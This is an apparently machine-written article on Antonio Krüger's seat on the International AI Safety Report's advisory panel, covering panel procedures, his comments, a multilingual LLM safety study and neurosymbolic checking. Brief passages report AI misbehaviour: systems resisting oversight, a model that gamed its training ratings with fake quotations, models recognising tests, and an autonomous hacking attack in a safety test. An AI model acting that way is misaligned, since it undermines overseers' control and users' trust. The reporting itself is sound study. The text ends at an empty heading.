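# Antonio Krüger on the Expert Advisory Panel of the International AI Safety Report

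## The report, the panel and Germany's choice of Krüger

Antonio Krüger is a German computer scientist and the chief executive of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). Since February 2024 he has held Germany's seat on the Expert Advisory Panel of the International AI Safety Report, a recurring survey of research on what advanced AI systems can do, what harm they may cause and how to limit that harm. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, chairs the report and decides its final text. Governments and international organisations nominate the panel's members, who advise him.

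### From Bletchley Park to the 2026 report

The report began at the AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and Germany attended. The summit chair's statement of 2 November, published by the UK government as *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), recorded the participants' agreement to support an independent report on "frontier AI", meaning the most advanced models of the day. Britain commissioned Bengio to chair it and promised a secretariat. His team was to summarise existing research without producing new findings or making policy recommendations. The statement also provided for the advisory panel on which Krüger has a seat, made up of representatives from the countries at the summit "and other partner countries".

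The project has changed its name more than once, which makes the early documents hard to match up. A UK government press release of 1 February 2024, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, introduced the panel and a new title, the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety. By the first full edition, the title was International AI Safety Report.

The interim report came out on 17 May 2024, as Buckley (2024) noted for the trade association techUK in *DSIT releases the interim International Scientific Report*, in time for the Seoul summit later that month. The writers finished the first full report on 5 December 2024, and it was published on 29 January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February. The project's rules of procedure, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), had scheduled it for the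 last quarter of 2024. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) announced the second full report on 3 February 2026, in time for a summit in India that month. Across the three reports, the number of contributing experts grew from 75 to 96 to more than 100.

All three versions deal with general-purpose AI. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) defined it as AI that "can perform a wide variety of tasks", and the later editions kept the idea. The model behind a chatbot qualifies because it can draft a letter, write a program and describe a photograph, while a program that only plays chess does not.

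The reports sort the risks of such systems into three groups. Malicious use covers deliberate harm, such as scams that use AI-generated content. Malfunctions cause unintended harm, such as when a user acts on a falsehood that a chatbot stated as fact. Systemic risks come from widespread use across a society and can arise even when each system works as designed. Every edition includes labour market disruption as an example.

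The three labels have stayed the same, but the risks under them have changed. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, counted six systemic risks: to jobs, the balance of AI research between countries, market competition, the environment, privacy and copyright. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) kept only the risk to jobs and added a risk to human autonomy. They had narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new United Nations scientific panel. Bias, previously listed under malfunctions, also lost its section. Krüger's comments on the report in January 2025 and February 2026 therefore concern two texts of rather different breadth.

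### Krüger and DFKI

Krüger's field is human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how software can adapt to them. His DFKI web page, *Antonio Krüger*, lists his research areas as intelligent user interfaces, user modelling (software that builds a picture of its user), cognitive science and ubiquitous computing, which puts computers into everyday surroundings. According to DFKI's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), he received his doctorate from Saarland University in 1999, became a professor of geoinformatics at Münster in 2004 and returned to Saarland as professor of computer science in 2009. From 2009 to 2018 he also directed DFKI's Innovative Retail Laboratory. The supervisory board made him chief executive on 7 November 2019, after his predecessor, Jana Koehler, gave up the post by mutual agreement, as DFKI (2019) announced the next day. He still leads DFKI's Cognitive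 Assistants research department.

Little of this is research on the safety of general-purpose AI in the narrow sense. It is still relevant, because a person's ability to notice that a system has gone wrong and step in depends on the interface as well as the model. Krüger had also advised politicians before, as a member of the German parliament's study commission on artificial intelligence, which dealt with social responsibility and the technology's economic, social and ecological potential.

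DFKI is a non-profit public-private partnership founded in 1988, with its main sites in Kaiserslautern, Saarbrücken, Bremen, Lower Saxony and Darmstadt. Its *Company Profile* describes it as Germany's leading research centre for innovative commercial software that uses AI. Its project funding comes from the European Union, federal ministries, the German states, the German Research Foundation (the country's main funder of basic research) and industrial partners.

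Companies also own shares in DFKI. An older DFKI list of shareholders includes Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, alongside German firms such as BMW and SAP. Google and Microsoft build general-purpose AI, so Krüger has run an institute partly owned by firms whose products the report assesses. This is relevant to his role on the panel, but there is no published evidence that a shareholder ever influenced his advice. The two companies could also comment more directly, because Google DeepMind and Microsoft were among the industry reviewers of the 2025 report.

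### The nomination

Under the rules of February 2024, each government chose its own panel member. The British government has since overwritten its original membership list, so the earliest remaining record of Germany's choice is a second-hand account of the launch by TechRound, a British news site, which named Krüger as the German member.

Krüger is on the contributor lists of the interim report and the 2025 report. The UK government's notice *International AI Safety Report*, last updated on 4 July 2025, lists him as a panel member and gives his title as chief executive of DFKI. When Bengio's team issued a shorter Key Update between the 2025 and 2026 reports, DFKI again described him as the representative appointed by the German government, in *First key update to the AI Safety Report*. The 2026 report lists only the countries and organisations that nominated panel members, including Germany,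 and refers readers to a website for the members' names. DFKI states in *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026) that Krüger "is the German representative" on the panel.

Krüger's two years on the panel were normal, although the rules called for a review of the membership after every summit. Of the 32 people on the interim report's list, 26 also appear in both the 2025 report and the British list of July 2025. There is no record of whether the German government ever reconsidered its choice.

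No public source, in German or English, names the ministry that chose Krüger or gives its reasons. DFKI's release on the 2025 report, *AI Safety Report published as a prelude to the AI Action Summit*, attributes the appointment to "the German government". The German original, *AI Safety Report erscheint als Auftakt zum AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), uses the word "Bundesregierung", which means the federal government as a whole. Krüger's curriculum vitae and web page both list many advisory posts but leave out the panel, and the web page mentions the report only among its news items.

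The government could have explained its choice of Krüger in its answer to a parliamentary question on AI risks, printed as the Bundestag's *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen und Maßnahmen der Bundesregierung* (2025), but it mentioned neither him nor the panel. It did write that it draws on the International AI Safety Report for information about general-purpose models, and that the report came out of a summit in which Germany took part. The Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation, which sent the answer, has existed only since May 2025 and cannot have made the original nomination. Other governments have been more open about their own members. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025), a page on its industry department's website, names Bronwyn Fox as the country's representative.

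Germany may have chosen Krüger because he led a large national research centre with public backing and already knew parliament's debate on AI from the inside, though this is a guess.

### Who else sat on the panel

The panel started with 32 members, one each for 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. Official descriptions differ slightly on how that number is made up. The rules of February 2024 provide for 31 representatives of the nations present at Bletchley Park and one UN nominee, which adds up only if the EU counts as a nation. But the statement of November 2023 lists 29 countries and the EU as participants, one country short of the panel's 30. New Zealand is not on that list, yet it had a panel member, Gill Jolly, by the time of the interim report. The launch press release more safely refers to the nations "invited" to the summit.

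The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, added a nominee for the 2025 report, bringing the number of nominating parties to 33. The 2026 report has 32 again because the United States is absent.

A few of the seats show how differently governments used their nominations.

| Country | Interim report, May 2024 | 2025 report, January 2025 | British list, July 2025 |
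|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Antonio Krüger, DFKI | Krüger | Krüger |
| France | Guillaume Avrin, General Directorate of Enterprises | Avrin | Avrin |
| United States | Saif M. Khan, Department of Commerce | Khan | Abby Warren, Department of Commerce |
| India | Balaraman Ravindran, Indian Institute of Technology Madras | Ravindran | Ravindran |
| China | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Zeng | Zeng |

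France sent the official who coordinates its national AI policy. The United States also sent officials, and by July 2025 its member was a government lawyer, the Commerce Department's deputy general counsel for artificial intelligence and technology. India and China both nominated professors, though Zeng's employer is a state research academy and not a university in the usual sense. About half of the 30 countries in the 2025 report chose somebody from a ministry, a state agency or a government science office, while six chose academics. (The British list of July 2025 is a poor basis for this count. It gives South Korea's member, a professor in Seoul, the job title of the Nigerian one, evidently a copying slip.)

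Germany did neither. The closest parallel to Krüger is Spain's member, Nuria Oliver, who directs the research institute ELLIS Alicante. Japan nominated someone further from government, Sony's chief technology officer Hiroaki Kitano.

Every member had the same formal standing as an adviser to the Chair, but these differences may have affected continuity. Seven seats changed hands or were empty at some point between the interim report and July 2025, and officials had held five of them: those of Kenya, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom, the United States and the OECD. Seven cases are too few to prove much, but officials change jobs when governments and ministries reshuffle, while the head of a research institute does not have to.

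An official is also better placed to bring the findings into a ministry because they already work in one. Krüger has had to do that from outside, as the head of an institute that depends heavily on public money and has its own stake in how Germany funds AI research. This is relevant to his public comments on the reports, which call for more investment in such research, among other things.

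## What panel members were asked to do

Krüger's job on the panel was to advise Yoshua Bengio, the Chair. He could comment on drafts, argue for changes in meetings and, if Bengio still disagreed, put his own view on record in the report. He could not vote on the text or veto it. These terms come from the principles and procedures that the UK government published on 1 February 2024, the day it announced the panel.

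### From nomination to near-final draft

After each government had nominated a member, the Secretariat assembled the panel. The Secretariat is the staff who run the project, most of them at the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), a government body that tests advanced AI models. The rules called for at least two panel meetings per report, chaired by Bengio, where members would give feedback on drafts. The Secretariat collected the comments and coordinated the resulting edits.

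According to Bengio's foreword to the interim report, members first helped shape its scope and later commented on the full draft. They probably had a better chance of changing the report at the first stage. Once Bengio had limited it to general-purpose AI, a member who wanted a chapter on facial recognition, for example, could hardly get one by commenting on the draft.

Bengio and the Secretariat had to seek consensus among the panel members. If the meetings did not produce consensus, Bengio decided. The panel then received a near-final version of the report, and members who still disagreed could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

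For the interim report, the panel had to do all of this in the fifteen weeks between its launch and the report's publication. Bengio conceded in a closing note that, because time was short, the report left out many important issues or mentioned them only briefly.

### What only Bengio could decide

Bengio had the final say on the report's scope, the membership of the writing group and the content, down to the wording. He could have kept a sentence even if all 32 panel members had wanted it removed, and they could only have recorded their objection.

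Accounts of this division of power differ slightly. The interim report and the 2025 report both attribute "full discretion" over the content to the experts who wrote them, led by the Chair. Krüger was not one of these writers. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a short summary on Bengio's website (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), extends the discretion to all of the more than 100 contributing experts, which would include the panel. The 2026 report itself reserves it for the writing team, which fits the rules.

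The ban on policy recommendations applied to everyone, including Bengio. The interim report stays within it by describing technical methods "that developers can employ and regulators can require", so governments can see what they could demand without being advised to demand it. Krüger could use his comments to dispute how well such a method works, but he could not expect to get a call for a new law or research programme into the text. The ban covered only the report, so members were free to make such calls in public, as he later did.

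### One member's printed dissent

The interim report has a section near the end headed "Differing views". It contains two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, who was Ireland's panel member.

In the first, Seoighe objected that the general tone was too negative. He accepted that the report described the future of AI as open. But he thought its language could suggest that the outlook for humanity was bleak whatever anyone did, and that this could weaken the report's effect on policymakers.

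In the second entry, Seoighe asked for future editions to assess generative AI's effects on society, for example on education, democratic processes and how people get information, and to cover regulatory approaches that could reduce the harm. He also wanted them to explain how human rights assessments can limit risks before anyone builds or deploys a system, and called the absence of that subject a significant omission.

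A printed dissent put a panel member's view on record but did not oblige Bengio to act on it, and later editions only partly matched Seoighe's views. The 2025 report states in its opening pages that AI, in most applications, helps people and organisations to be more effective. That sentence is missing from the matching page of the interim report. It is consistent with Seoighe's complaint about tone, though no document links the two. On human rights, the project moved further from his position, as the 2026 report has a narrower scope and leaves them to other assessments.

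Krüger recorded no differing view in the interim report, and neither did 30 other members. Only Seoighe's disagreements appear under a name. Krüger's silence does not prove that he agreed with the whole report, because the offer to record a view was voluntary and covered only disagreements that remained after the revisions. If Bengio accepted one of Krüger's comments, the finished text would not show it. If he rejected one, Krüger may have thought it too small for a public objection. A government's nominee also has reason to hesitate to object in print, because readers may take the objection as the government's own. The interim report's contributors also state collectively, "We continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major".

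The table of contents of the 2025 report lists no section on differing views. A member could still have objected in a footnote, which the rules also allowed.

We found no public record of which passages Krüger commented on in any edition. The rules required an open and publicly known process but did not require the Secretariat to publish members' comments. When DFKI announced the second Key Update, on technical safeguards and risk management, it said Krüger had contributed to the update but gave no further detail.

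### Promoting a report without endorsing it

The interim report and the 2025 report both carry a disclaimer that the text does not represent the views of the Chair, of any individual writer or adviser, or of the governments that supported the work. So nobody can cite a passage as Krüger's opinion or as German policy just because he is listed as a contributor. Taken literally, the disclaimer also covered Bengio, the Chair, which was odd because he had the final say on every sentence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) softened the wording to "does not necessarily represent", which allows for members who agree with the text.

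According to the UK government's list of panel members, they also "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries", a task that the principles and procedures do not mention. This expectation dates from the panel's first weeks. When Spain's member took her seat in February 2024, de Miguel described it in *Nuria Oliver joins International Scientific Expert Advisory Panel on Advanced AI Safety* and said its purpose was to help policymakers and technologists make informed decisions.

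Promoting the report is compatible with the disclaimer, because members can explain the findings in their own country and then add their own opinion, as Krüger did in DFKI's press release on the 2025 report. In Australia, the government did some of this promotion itself. Its web page *International AI safety report 2026* summarises the findings and names the country's new panel member, Liming Zhu of the national science agency CSIRO.

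### What changed for the 2026 report

The February 2026 report describes the panel's role more narrowly than the 2024 rules did. Members "provided technical feedback only", a phrase the first Key Update had already used in October 2025. Neither the report nor the panel endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach.

It is hard to tell how much this changed Krüger's work. The report had never been allowed to recommend policies, so the new wording may only have made that limit explicit for readers who took a government nominee's name as a sign of the government's approval. But the description of the review process is also less detailed than before. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the panel, the senior advisers (prominent researchers chosen by Bengio) and reviewers from industry and civil society. The writers and Bengio considered the feedback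 and used it "where appropriate". The description doesn't mention seeking consensus within the panel or offering to print differing views.

It is uncertain whether Krüger still had the right to a printed dissent in 2026. The 2024 procedures applied only to the interim report and the 2025 report, and the UK government was supposed to review and update them before any further edition. The government's page for the procedures records only one change up to July 2025, a new list of members. A revised version might settle the question, but none has been found.

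The membership also changed between the first Key Update, which still counted 30 countries, and the 2026 report, when the United States was no longer included. Bengio said the US had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. It is not known whether the US government objected to the content or was simply withdrawing from another international project. The 2024 rules include no step for governments to sign the report, so backing it presumably meant little more than staying on the list of nominating countries.

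The "technical feedback only" wording came before that change. Its purpose may have been to keep hesitant governments involved, though no document gives the reason.

### Why have government nominees at all?

When it launched the panel, the UK government cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, as an inspiration for the panel's principles. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) explains that representatives of 195 governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. The AI panel's members were not asked to do this. Line-by-line approval makes it hard for a government to disown the findings later, but a full IPCC assessment typically takes five to seven years. Bengio's team had about a year for the first full report, and an assessment of AI that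 took five years would be too out of date to be useful.

The argument for having governments nominate panel members is that good science does not win political acceptance by itself. Pouget and colleagues hold that policymakers accept findings more readily when they have taken part in the drafting. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a proposal for that AI research conference, similarly attributes the IPCC's credibility to governments helping to select the experts and set the scope while the scientists stay independent. In the weaker version that Bengio's project adopted, governments choose the advisers and Bengio chooses the writers. Germany therefore had a government-chosen adviser who knew the drafts and could explain them at home.

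The worry is that governments have a stake in the conclusions. A country that hopes to build its own AI industry may dislike a report devoted to risks, and Pouget and colleagues mention China and France as examples. Critics have accused the IPCC of overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) raised the same problem and expected an IPCC-like body for AI to face similar pressure, since leading developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down their systems' risks.

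Nominations can also let in interests that the Chair wanted to keep out. Bengio took no input from private-sector representatives for the interim report, to avoid conflicts of interest. Yet the panel included a Sony executive, and Krüger's institute, DFKI, has technology companies among its shareholders. The rules required transparency about contributors' interests, but the published lists give little more than each member's employer, so readers can't learn from them who owns DFKI. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed an explicit limit for the United Nations panel of at most three experts with industry ties in each working group.

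Bengio's authority addresses much of this worry. A government that wanted a milder report had to convince him, and if it failed, its nominee could object only in print and by name. Seoighe's objection went on a separate page, whereas in a body that needs everyone's approval, the writers might have had to negotiate the tone of the whole report with him. The same arrangement meant that the United States could withdraw its support in 2026 without stopping publication.

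It does not protect the report equally well from every government. Britain picked Bengio and hosts the Secretariat, which handles the panel's comments and advises him on whom to appoint as writers. Accounts also differ on who set the rules. Pouget and colleagues write that the UK government set them unilaterally, while the government's own page for the 2025 report describes them as "agreed by the Chair and Expert Advisory Panel". Both could be true if British officials wrote the rules and the members accepted them. On the same page, the government claims there was "no industry or government influence over the content". That is an overstatement, because officials from several governments sat on the panel and commented on the drafts. It would be more accurate to write that no government could dictate the content, and there is no evidence that one did.

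The United Nations has since used an open call to choose experts for its own scientific panel on AI, and received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of the applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Governments had a say through the General Assembly, but none has its own seat to fill, as Germany did when it chose Krüger.

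## Krüger's comments on the January 2025 report

Krüger's main public statements on the 2025 report are three quotations in a DFKI press release of 29 January 2025, the day the report came out. He called the report a good, comprehensive assessment of AI's risks and named faulty AI systems as the greatest danger. He also recommended neurosymbolic systems, which combine components learned from data with explicitly written knowledge or rules, and urged Germany and Europe to invest more in safety technology. The quotations total six sentences, so interpreting them depends heavily on individual words.

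Little else is on record, and no comment by Krüger on the interim report has turned up. Before the panel existed, he talked about AI risk in an interview with the technology site ComputerBase that appears in Saarland Informatics Campus' *Warum KI nicht die Menschheit auslöscht und wieso Open Source hilft* ("Why AI won't wipe out humanity and why open source helps", 2023). On 10 February 2025, during the Paris summit, he spoke live on the German television news programme Tagesthemen about AI's opportunities and challenges. Later that year, according to Saarland University (2025), he told the broadcaster BR24 that AI would not "kill" our future. He then gave a newspaper interview about Germany's place in the AI race. The published notices of these three 2025 interviews do not mention the report.

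The rest of the press release is DFKI's own summary, which is firmer than the report in places. For example, DFKI wrote that privacy "must be ensured" throughout an AI system's life, a demand that neither Krüger nor Bengio made. The matching passage of the report only describes methods for protecting privacy.

### Faulty systems as the greatest danger

"I see the greatest danger in faulty AI systems," Krüger said. He said AI that does not function "in our interests" could become an important part of everyday life and have "a creeping influence on society". "Faulty" could describe systems that make mistakes at the right task, or systems that work competently towards an aim nobody wanted. The German version from DFKI allows both readings. Its word for faulty, "fehlerbehaftet", suggests errors, but "nicht in unserem Sinne" (roughly, "not the way we want") also covers wrong aims.

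The 2025 report, which the UK government published, covers the two problems in separate sections. The section on reliability mostly describes failures that had already happened. Lawyers had relied on AI-written briefs that cited non-existent precedents, and an AI system had cited a reduced fare for bereaved passengers that did not exist. The report attributes such failures both to technical limits and to users who expect too much of the systems. Evidence of how common they are was limited.

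The section on loss of control covers future scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Most of it concerns systems that actively resist oversight. The report found broad consensus that AI at the time was not capable of this. In July 2026, Saarland Informatics Campus' *Saarbrücker Experte besorgt über autonomen Hackerangriff von OpenAI-KI* (2026) reported that OpenAI models had carried out a hacking attack on their own during a safety test. An unnamed expert at DFKI wanted politicians and the public to treat it as a wake-up call.

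Krüger's word "creeping" fits what the report calls "passive" loss of control better than it fits a made-up fare or a machine that resists shutdown. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems and stop checking them, either out of trust or because the decisions come too fast to follow. The word might also fit a risk described in the section on bias. Some early evidence suggests that politically slanted chatbots can shift their users' opinions, which could add up to a large effect if many people use the same few systems.

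Unreliability and wrong aims can also be hard to tell apart. The writers describe an experiment in which a system was trained to summarise texts using ratings from people who were short of time. Its summaries became more convincing but less accurate, and often included fake quotations. A user would call that system unreliable, but the cause was that its training rewarded approval when the developers wanted accuracy.

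Krüger probably meant unreliability above all, because his next quotation is about improving "the reliability of AI". In either case the ranking is his own, since the report deliberately does not rank its risks, according to the Associated Press' *General purpose AI could lead to array of new risks*. The report does separate them by evidence, counting unreliability, bias, scams and privacy violations among the well-established harms, while evidence on large job losses, AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control was still emerging. Putting faulty systems first, as Krüger did, is consistent with ranking by evidence. Ranking by the worst possible outcome would give a different order, since some experts believed that loss of control could end in human extinction.

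### A fault that depends on the language

DFKI's release also cites *LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2024), which tested around 40 language models in English, German, French, Italian and Spanish to find out whether each model is equally safe in all five. Users could easily miss a difference in safety between languages. Three of the paper's eight authors, not including Krüger, list DFKI as an affiliation.

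The researchers started from an existing English collection of risky requests, sorted into 32 categories such as tax crime and cannabis. They translated each request with three systems and used a quality-scoring program to pick the best translation. This produced about 15,000 prompts per language, or 75,000 in total. Another AI model, Llama Guard 3, classified each answer as safe or unsafe, and people reviewed a random sample of its classifications. A model counted as safe if at least 99% of its answers passed.

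None of the ten models that Friedrich and colleagues studied in depth reached 99% safe answers in all five languages. The table gives the percentages for three of them.

| Model and requests | English | German | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, all requests | 97.2 | 99.0 | 98.8 |
| Llama 3.1, propaganda | 55.1 | 96.5 | 96.1 |
| Llama 3, all requests | 97.8 | 97.4 | 95.5 |
| Llama 3, tax crime | 100 | 93.0 | 67.7 |
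| Aya 23, all requests | 68.8 | 66.6 | 63.4 |

(These figures come from a revised version of the paper, which includes models released after DFKI's press release.)

Llama 3.1 wrote a fake news article about Donald Trump in English but refused to write one in German. The researchers had expected a model to be safest in English, its main language. The 2025 report mentions harmful behaviour in languages that are scarce in a model's training data, but this study found differences in safety between widely used European languages, and English was sometimes the least safe.

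In its German release, DFKI calls the differences "gravierend" (serious). That is fair for certain kinds of request, but for most of the ten models, overall scores differ by less than three percentage points between languages.

The researchers also checked how often a model behaved the same way when given the same prompt in two languages. QwQ-32B did so for 94.7% of prompts in English and German, although about 97% of its answers were safe in each language. The researchers took low matching rates as a sign that the inconsistency is worse than the overall scores suggest. But chance alone would produce almost the same rate for QwQ-32B. If the unsafe answers fell on prompts at random in each language, the expected match would be 0.9763 × 0.9711 + 0.0237 × 0.0289, or about 94.9%. The models also choose their words partly at random, so the same German question asked twice might get one safe answer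 and one unsafe one. Chance cannot explain a gap as large as Llama 3.1's on propaganda, however.

### Neurosymbolic systems

Krüger proposed neurosymbolic AI as a technical remedy, saying it "could be a great asset" to reliability. He described it as a combination of "data-driven building blocks and formalized world knowledge". In a simple version, a learned model produces an answer and a program checks it against written rules.

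In an invented example, a railway charges €40 for an adult ticket, children under six travel free, and older children pay half. A woman asks its chatbot what she will pay for herself and her children, aged four and nine.

1. The language model turns her message into facts: one adult, one child aged four and one child aged nine.
2. It proposes a price of €80, having charged half fare for both children.
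3. The checking program applies the rules and gets 40 + 0 + 20 = €60. It rejects the proposal and names the rule that the model broke.
4. The model corrects its answer to €60.

The model still makes mistakes, but this one does not reach the customer. The same check would stop an invented fare for bereaved passengers, because the rules contain no such fare. The check also provides a reason for each rejection. Such reasons are hard to get from a learned model alone, because methods for explaining a model's answers were still severely limited when the 2025 report came out.

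But the rules cover only what somebody has written down. If the woman wants to bring a bicycle and no rule mentions bicycles, the program must either refuse to answer or let the model's guess through. A mistake in step 1 is worse, because the customer then gets a wrong price that has passed a check. For example, if she writes that her daughter turns six tomorrow and that they are travelling next week, but the model records the girl's age as five, the program correctly works out that a five-year-old travels free. The model also may not interpret the German and Italian messages equally accurately, even though the fare rules are the same in both languages.

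Fares are also an easy case because the railway made the rules and can write them all down. Nobody has a complete set of rules for good medical advice or for what counts as propaganda.

The 2025 report discusses the approach as part of AI that is "safe by design". The writers describe a system with three parts:

- a specification of which outcomes are acceptable
- a world model, which predicts what an action would lead to
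- a verifier, which checks each action for unwanted predicted outcomes

They expect that a world model containing scientific knowledge will rely on "neuro-symbolic" hybrids of general-purpose AI and formal mathematics. This approach is attractive because a mathematical guarantee could hold even in untested situations. At the time, nobody had demonstrated a practically useful guarantee of this kind for general-purpose AI.

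Krüger made a more modest claim, saying that neurosymbolic systems "could" help but not how much. A fare checker can make a chatbot more reliable without proving that the chatbot is safe.

In February 2025, Krüger and three colleagues made a bolder claim in a joint DFKI text, *AI Action Summit*. It argues that scaling up generative models has "fundamental limitations" and presents "neuro-explicit" AI, much the same combination under another name, as the European alternative. The text credits this finding to "European research" but names no study.

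There was already evidence to the contrary. In a note at the front of the 2025 report, Bengio described early test results for OpenAI's o3 model, including a breakthrough in abstract reasoning that he and many other experts had thought was out of reach. A year later, DFKI itself wrote that systems that work through a problem in steps were giving more accurate results, particularly in mathematics and software development. Learned models had become more accurate by computing for longer, so a neurosymbolic system has to outperform models that are also improving.

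Some of Krüger's colleagues still expect symbolic methods to matter. In Müller's 2026 interview *We're Deploying Systems Faster Than We Can Build Safeguards*, DFKI's Daniel Sonntag explained why he thinks these methods will not disappear in the age of large language models. Mattis Hartwig, also of DFKI, told Müller in *Start From the Problem, Not From the Technology* that he sees symbolic ideas making a comeback inside language-model systems. If he is right, developers will be able to combine scaling with rules.

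These are the opinions of two researchers at Krüger's institute, not experimental results. A fair test would give the same questions to a language model with a rule checker and to one that uses the same amount of computing to check its own answers. It would have to count both the errors the rules catch and the correct answers they reject.

### Investment and regulation

Krüger also said that Germany and Europe must invest more in "safety-relevant technologies" and promote innovation as a solution, "not just aiming to contain risks with the help of regulation". This was his own view, since the report recommends no policies. The report also does not discuss how regulation affects the speed of AI development, so it does not support the idea that rules hold innovation back.

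The words "not just" make clear that Krüger was not asking for less regulation. He held this position before the panel existed. In August 2022 the DFKI chief executive gave the news service Table.Media an interview headlined "Regulation must not stifle innovation", in which he also argued that the planned EU law on AI could make Europe a pioneer. The joint text of February 2025 puts more weight on rules, calling for binding standards for trustworthy AI and describing clear regulation as a precondition for public acceptance.

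The best argument for Krüger's demand is that much of the necessary technology does not exist yet. When the report came out in January 2025, no training method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs, and a law cannot make companies use a safeguard that nobody has invented. Companies may not develop one by themselves, because much of the harm would fall on other people, possibly years later. The International AI Safety Report cites economic theory predicting that companies in this position will spend too little on safety, though it adds that empirical evidence is scarce.

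Public money could make up the difference, but Germany was not spending much. In its answer to the Bundestag, the government put its funding for interdisciplinary research on safe and ethically responsible AI at about €9.4 million in 2023 and €7.9 million in 2024. Another €50 million a year went to five university AI centres, which do some research of this kind alongside other work. Germany can also decide on funding for itself. The EU's AI Act already regulates AI models, and the government planned no additional national rules for them.

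The best argument against relying on investment rests on the same economics. A company that does not pay for the harm has little reason to adopt a safeguard that makes its product slower or more expensive, even one that public researchers offer for free, unless the law requires it to.

Rules can also create a market for safety technology. *Interview Corina Apachite und Ruth Janal*, published by Plattform Lernende Systeme, a government-funded German expert network, applies this argument to car-industry suppliers. Companies that invest early in complying with the AI Act secure access to the European market and show customers that their products are safe. Krüger made a related point at a technology event in Berlin, where, according to DFKI's *Prof Antonio Krüger at GITEX EUROPE*, he called for more investment and described Europe's approach to trustworthy AI as a competitive advantage. But customers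 can only prefer trustworthy AI if they can recognise it, which requires common standards and tests.

Timing also matters, because research takes years to pay off and people are already using general-purpose AI. The International AI Safety Report says that systems with guaranteed safety would need significant technical advances, and that regulation of current systems would have to focus on how companies train and develop them. It also warns that training methods change so quickly that regulators would find it hard to keep up, which gives Krüger's view some support.

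Krüger did not define "safety-relevant technologies". In its release, DFKI gives two examples from its own work. CERTAIN, a research centre for trusted AI, studies when a person can intervene in a running system, and MISSION KI works on certifying AI, especially for smaller companies. Both clearly qualify, but "promoting innovation" could cover far more. In the February text, DFKI said the €200 billion that the European Commission wanted to mobilise was for trustworthy AI. However, the plans included AI "gigafactories" meant to give Europe access to powerful models, and more computing power does not by itself make a model safer.

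Krüger was also arguing for his own sector. A government that took his advice could guard against this by deciding in advance how to split the money between preventing failures and building AI in general.

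## Krüger's 2026 comments and the German AI safety institute

In February 2026 Krüger called for a German AI safety institute, and in June the German government decided to create one. The timing is weak evidence that he influenced the decision, since others had made the same demand in early 2025 and Germany had endorsed the idea in 2024. The debate just before the decision was mostly about Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic with new hacking abilities, which Krüger had not mentioned.

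### The two Key Updates

Bengio's team published two short updates in the autumn of 2025 because a yearly report could not keep pace with the technology. The October update covered what AI models could do. Much of the recent progress came from models that work through a problem in steps. According to DFKI, models were also getting better at recognising whether a task was real or a test.

The November update was about safeguards. Developers had become better at training safe models and at detecting AI-generated content. But attackers could still get around the defences, and nobody had thoroughly studied how well many of the precautions work, as DFKI's *Second key update to the AI Safety Report* summarises it. Both notices name Krüger as a contributor, and neither quotes an opinion of his. (They also call the updates "interim reports", which has nothing to do with the interim report of May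 2024.)

### What Krüger asked for in February 2026

Krüger said more when the 2026 report came out on 3 February. In DFKI's press release, he said that Germany needed to "institutionalise on a national level" what the report already indicated. He wanted an institute that would monitor AI and its risks and continuously advise the federal government. "Other major AI nations are one step ahead of us in this regard," he said.

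He was right about the other nations. *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a position paper by the German digital industry association Bitkom, lists nine countries that already had such an institute, including Britain, the United States, France, Japan and China.

Krüger also said, "What we don't have yet is an airbag for AI," meaning a reliable mechanism that protects people "before major damage occurs". He was sure that research into trustworthy AI would help, but only if the EU backed its talk of AI sovereignty with investment in AI infrastructure and research. Sovereignty means not having to depend on foreign companies for an important technology. In September 2025, he and six co-authors had already published a strategy for a national AI infrastructure in *Cybernation Deutschland* (Binnig, Peters and colleagues, 2025).

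Krüger's 2026 call for investment also resembles what he said in January 2025, but the institute was new. In 2025 he had asked for investment in "safety-relevant technologies", while in 2026 he named AI infrastructure and research in general.

The institute's intended scope is less clear. The 2026 report had dropped topics such as bias and privacy, so an institute with the same scope would specialise in the risks of the most capable models, and another body would have to check, for example, whether a hiring program treats applicants fairly. Krüger did not say whether he wanted the institute to be limited in this way.

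His demand for continuous advice has held up better than some of the report's findings. According to DFKI's summary of the report, AI agents, which use tools such as web browsers to carry out tasks on their own, still fail at tasks with many steps, and AI-supported cyberattacks are not yet fully autonomous. Three months later, *Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität* (2026), a letter filed in the Bundestag's lobbying register, cited British tests in which Mythos carried out multi-stage attacks on company networks by itself. A ministry that relied on the February report alone would soon have been out of date, which is a good reason to have a standing institute.

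### The airbag comparison

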